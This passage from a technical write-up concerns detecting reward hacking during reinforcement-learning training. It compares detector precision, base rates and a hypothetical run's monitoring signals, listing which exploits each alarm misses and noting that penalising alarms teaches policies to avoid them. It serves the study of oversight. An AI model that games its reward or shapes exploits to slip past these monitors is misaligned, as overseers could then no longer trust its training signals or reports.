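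For reinforcement learning, the paper's later version reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that are right) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of exploits found). The original version of July 2025, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same two figures for six other detectors, without a stress test, so the figures aren't evidence that changing the responses improves detection. The figures come from 2,156 labelled episodes of video games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Two of the six original detectors compared the training reward with the true objective, so they needed a second checker, as the reward gap does.

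Precision also depends on how common exploits are. If 20% of the labelled episodes contained an exploit, a precision of 78.4% implies false alarms on about 5.6% of healthy episodes. Early in a run, when only 1% of rollouts are exploits, about one in eight of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A rise in the number of alarms could still be informative, but a single alarm would be weak evidence of an exploit.

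One way to stress-test an answer checker is to remove a response's opening phrase and check whether the verdict changes. This should expose a trigger word in an otherwise normal response. It would be less useful against a policy that appends an easy exercise, because removing the exercise changes the mathematics the verifier judges.

### The signals in one run

To compare the signals under the same conditions, we assume that the hypothetical exploit is five tokens long, that honest responses are 500 tokens long, and that honest accuracy stays at 40%. The exploit makes up half the batch at step 141.

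| Signal and alarm | Step | Also goes off when | Misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ten accepted rollouts on the hardest problems | About 50 | Rarely, if the reader is careful | Exploits that look like sound work | Minutes of reading |
| Accepted responses under 30 tokens reach 2% | 62 | Short answers are correct | Exploits of normal length | None |
| Reward gap, 1,000 rollouts | 65 | The reference gets worse | Exploits that both checkers accept | 1,000 judgments per audit |
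| Reward gap, 200 rollouts | 82 | The reference gets worse | Exploits that both checkers accept | 200 judgments per audit |
| Accuracy on 500 held-out problems falls by 6.6 points | 108 | The policy overfits | Exploits that replace only wrong answers | 500 responses per test |
| Verifier reward rises by 9 points | 111 | The policy learns | Exploits that replace accepted answers | None |
| KL divergence per token doubles | 111 | The policy changes its style | Trigger words in normal responses | A copy of the starting model |
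| Mean length falls by a fifth | 113 | Reasoning becomes concise | Exploits of normal length | None |
| Entropy per token falls by a tenth | 200 | Almost any policy trains | Long or varied exploits | None |

The curves logged by default change last, and most of them would also move if a real policy were genuinely improving. If the exploit were as long as a normal response, both length alarms would miss it, and KL divergence and entropy would change much less. Reading responses, rescoring them and running held-out tests might still detect the exploit.

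A faster exploit would set off the alarms in the same order, because the order depends on the exploit's prevalence when each alarm goes off, but the lead times would be shorter. In CHERRL, the HealthBench lexical exploit grew from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, about twice as fast in log-odds as this example. At that speed, an audit of 200 rollouts would give about 30 steps of warning instead of 59, and an engineer who audited every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

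Tests of the verifier can be run before any of these signals appear, but they can't predict when exploitation will start, and they find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. They are most useful for choosing between verifiers and for deciding which strings to count once training starts.

If a successful alarm is added to the reward as a penalty, the policy learns to avoid triggering it, and the alarm stops being independent evidence. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against a language-model monitor can also weaken a separate probe for deception.
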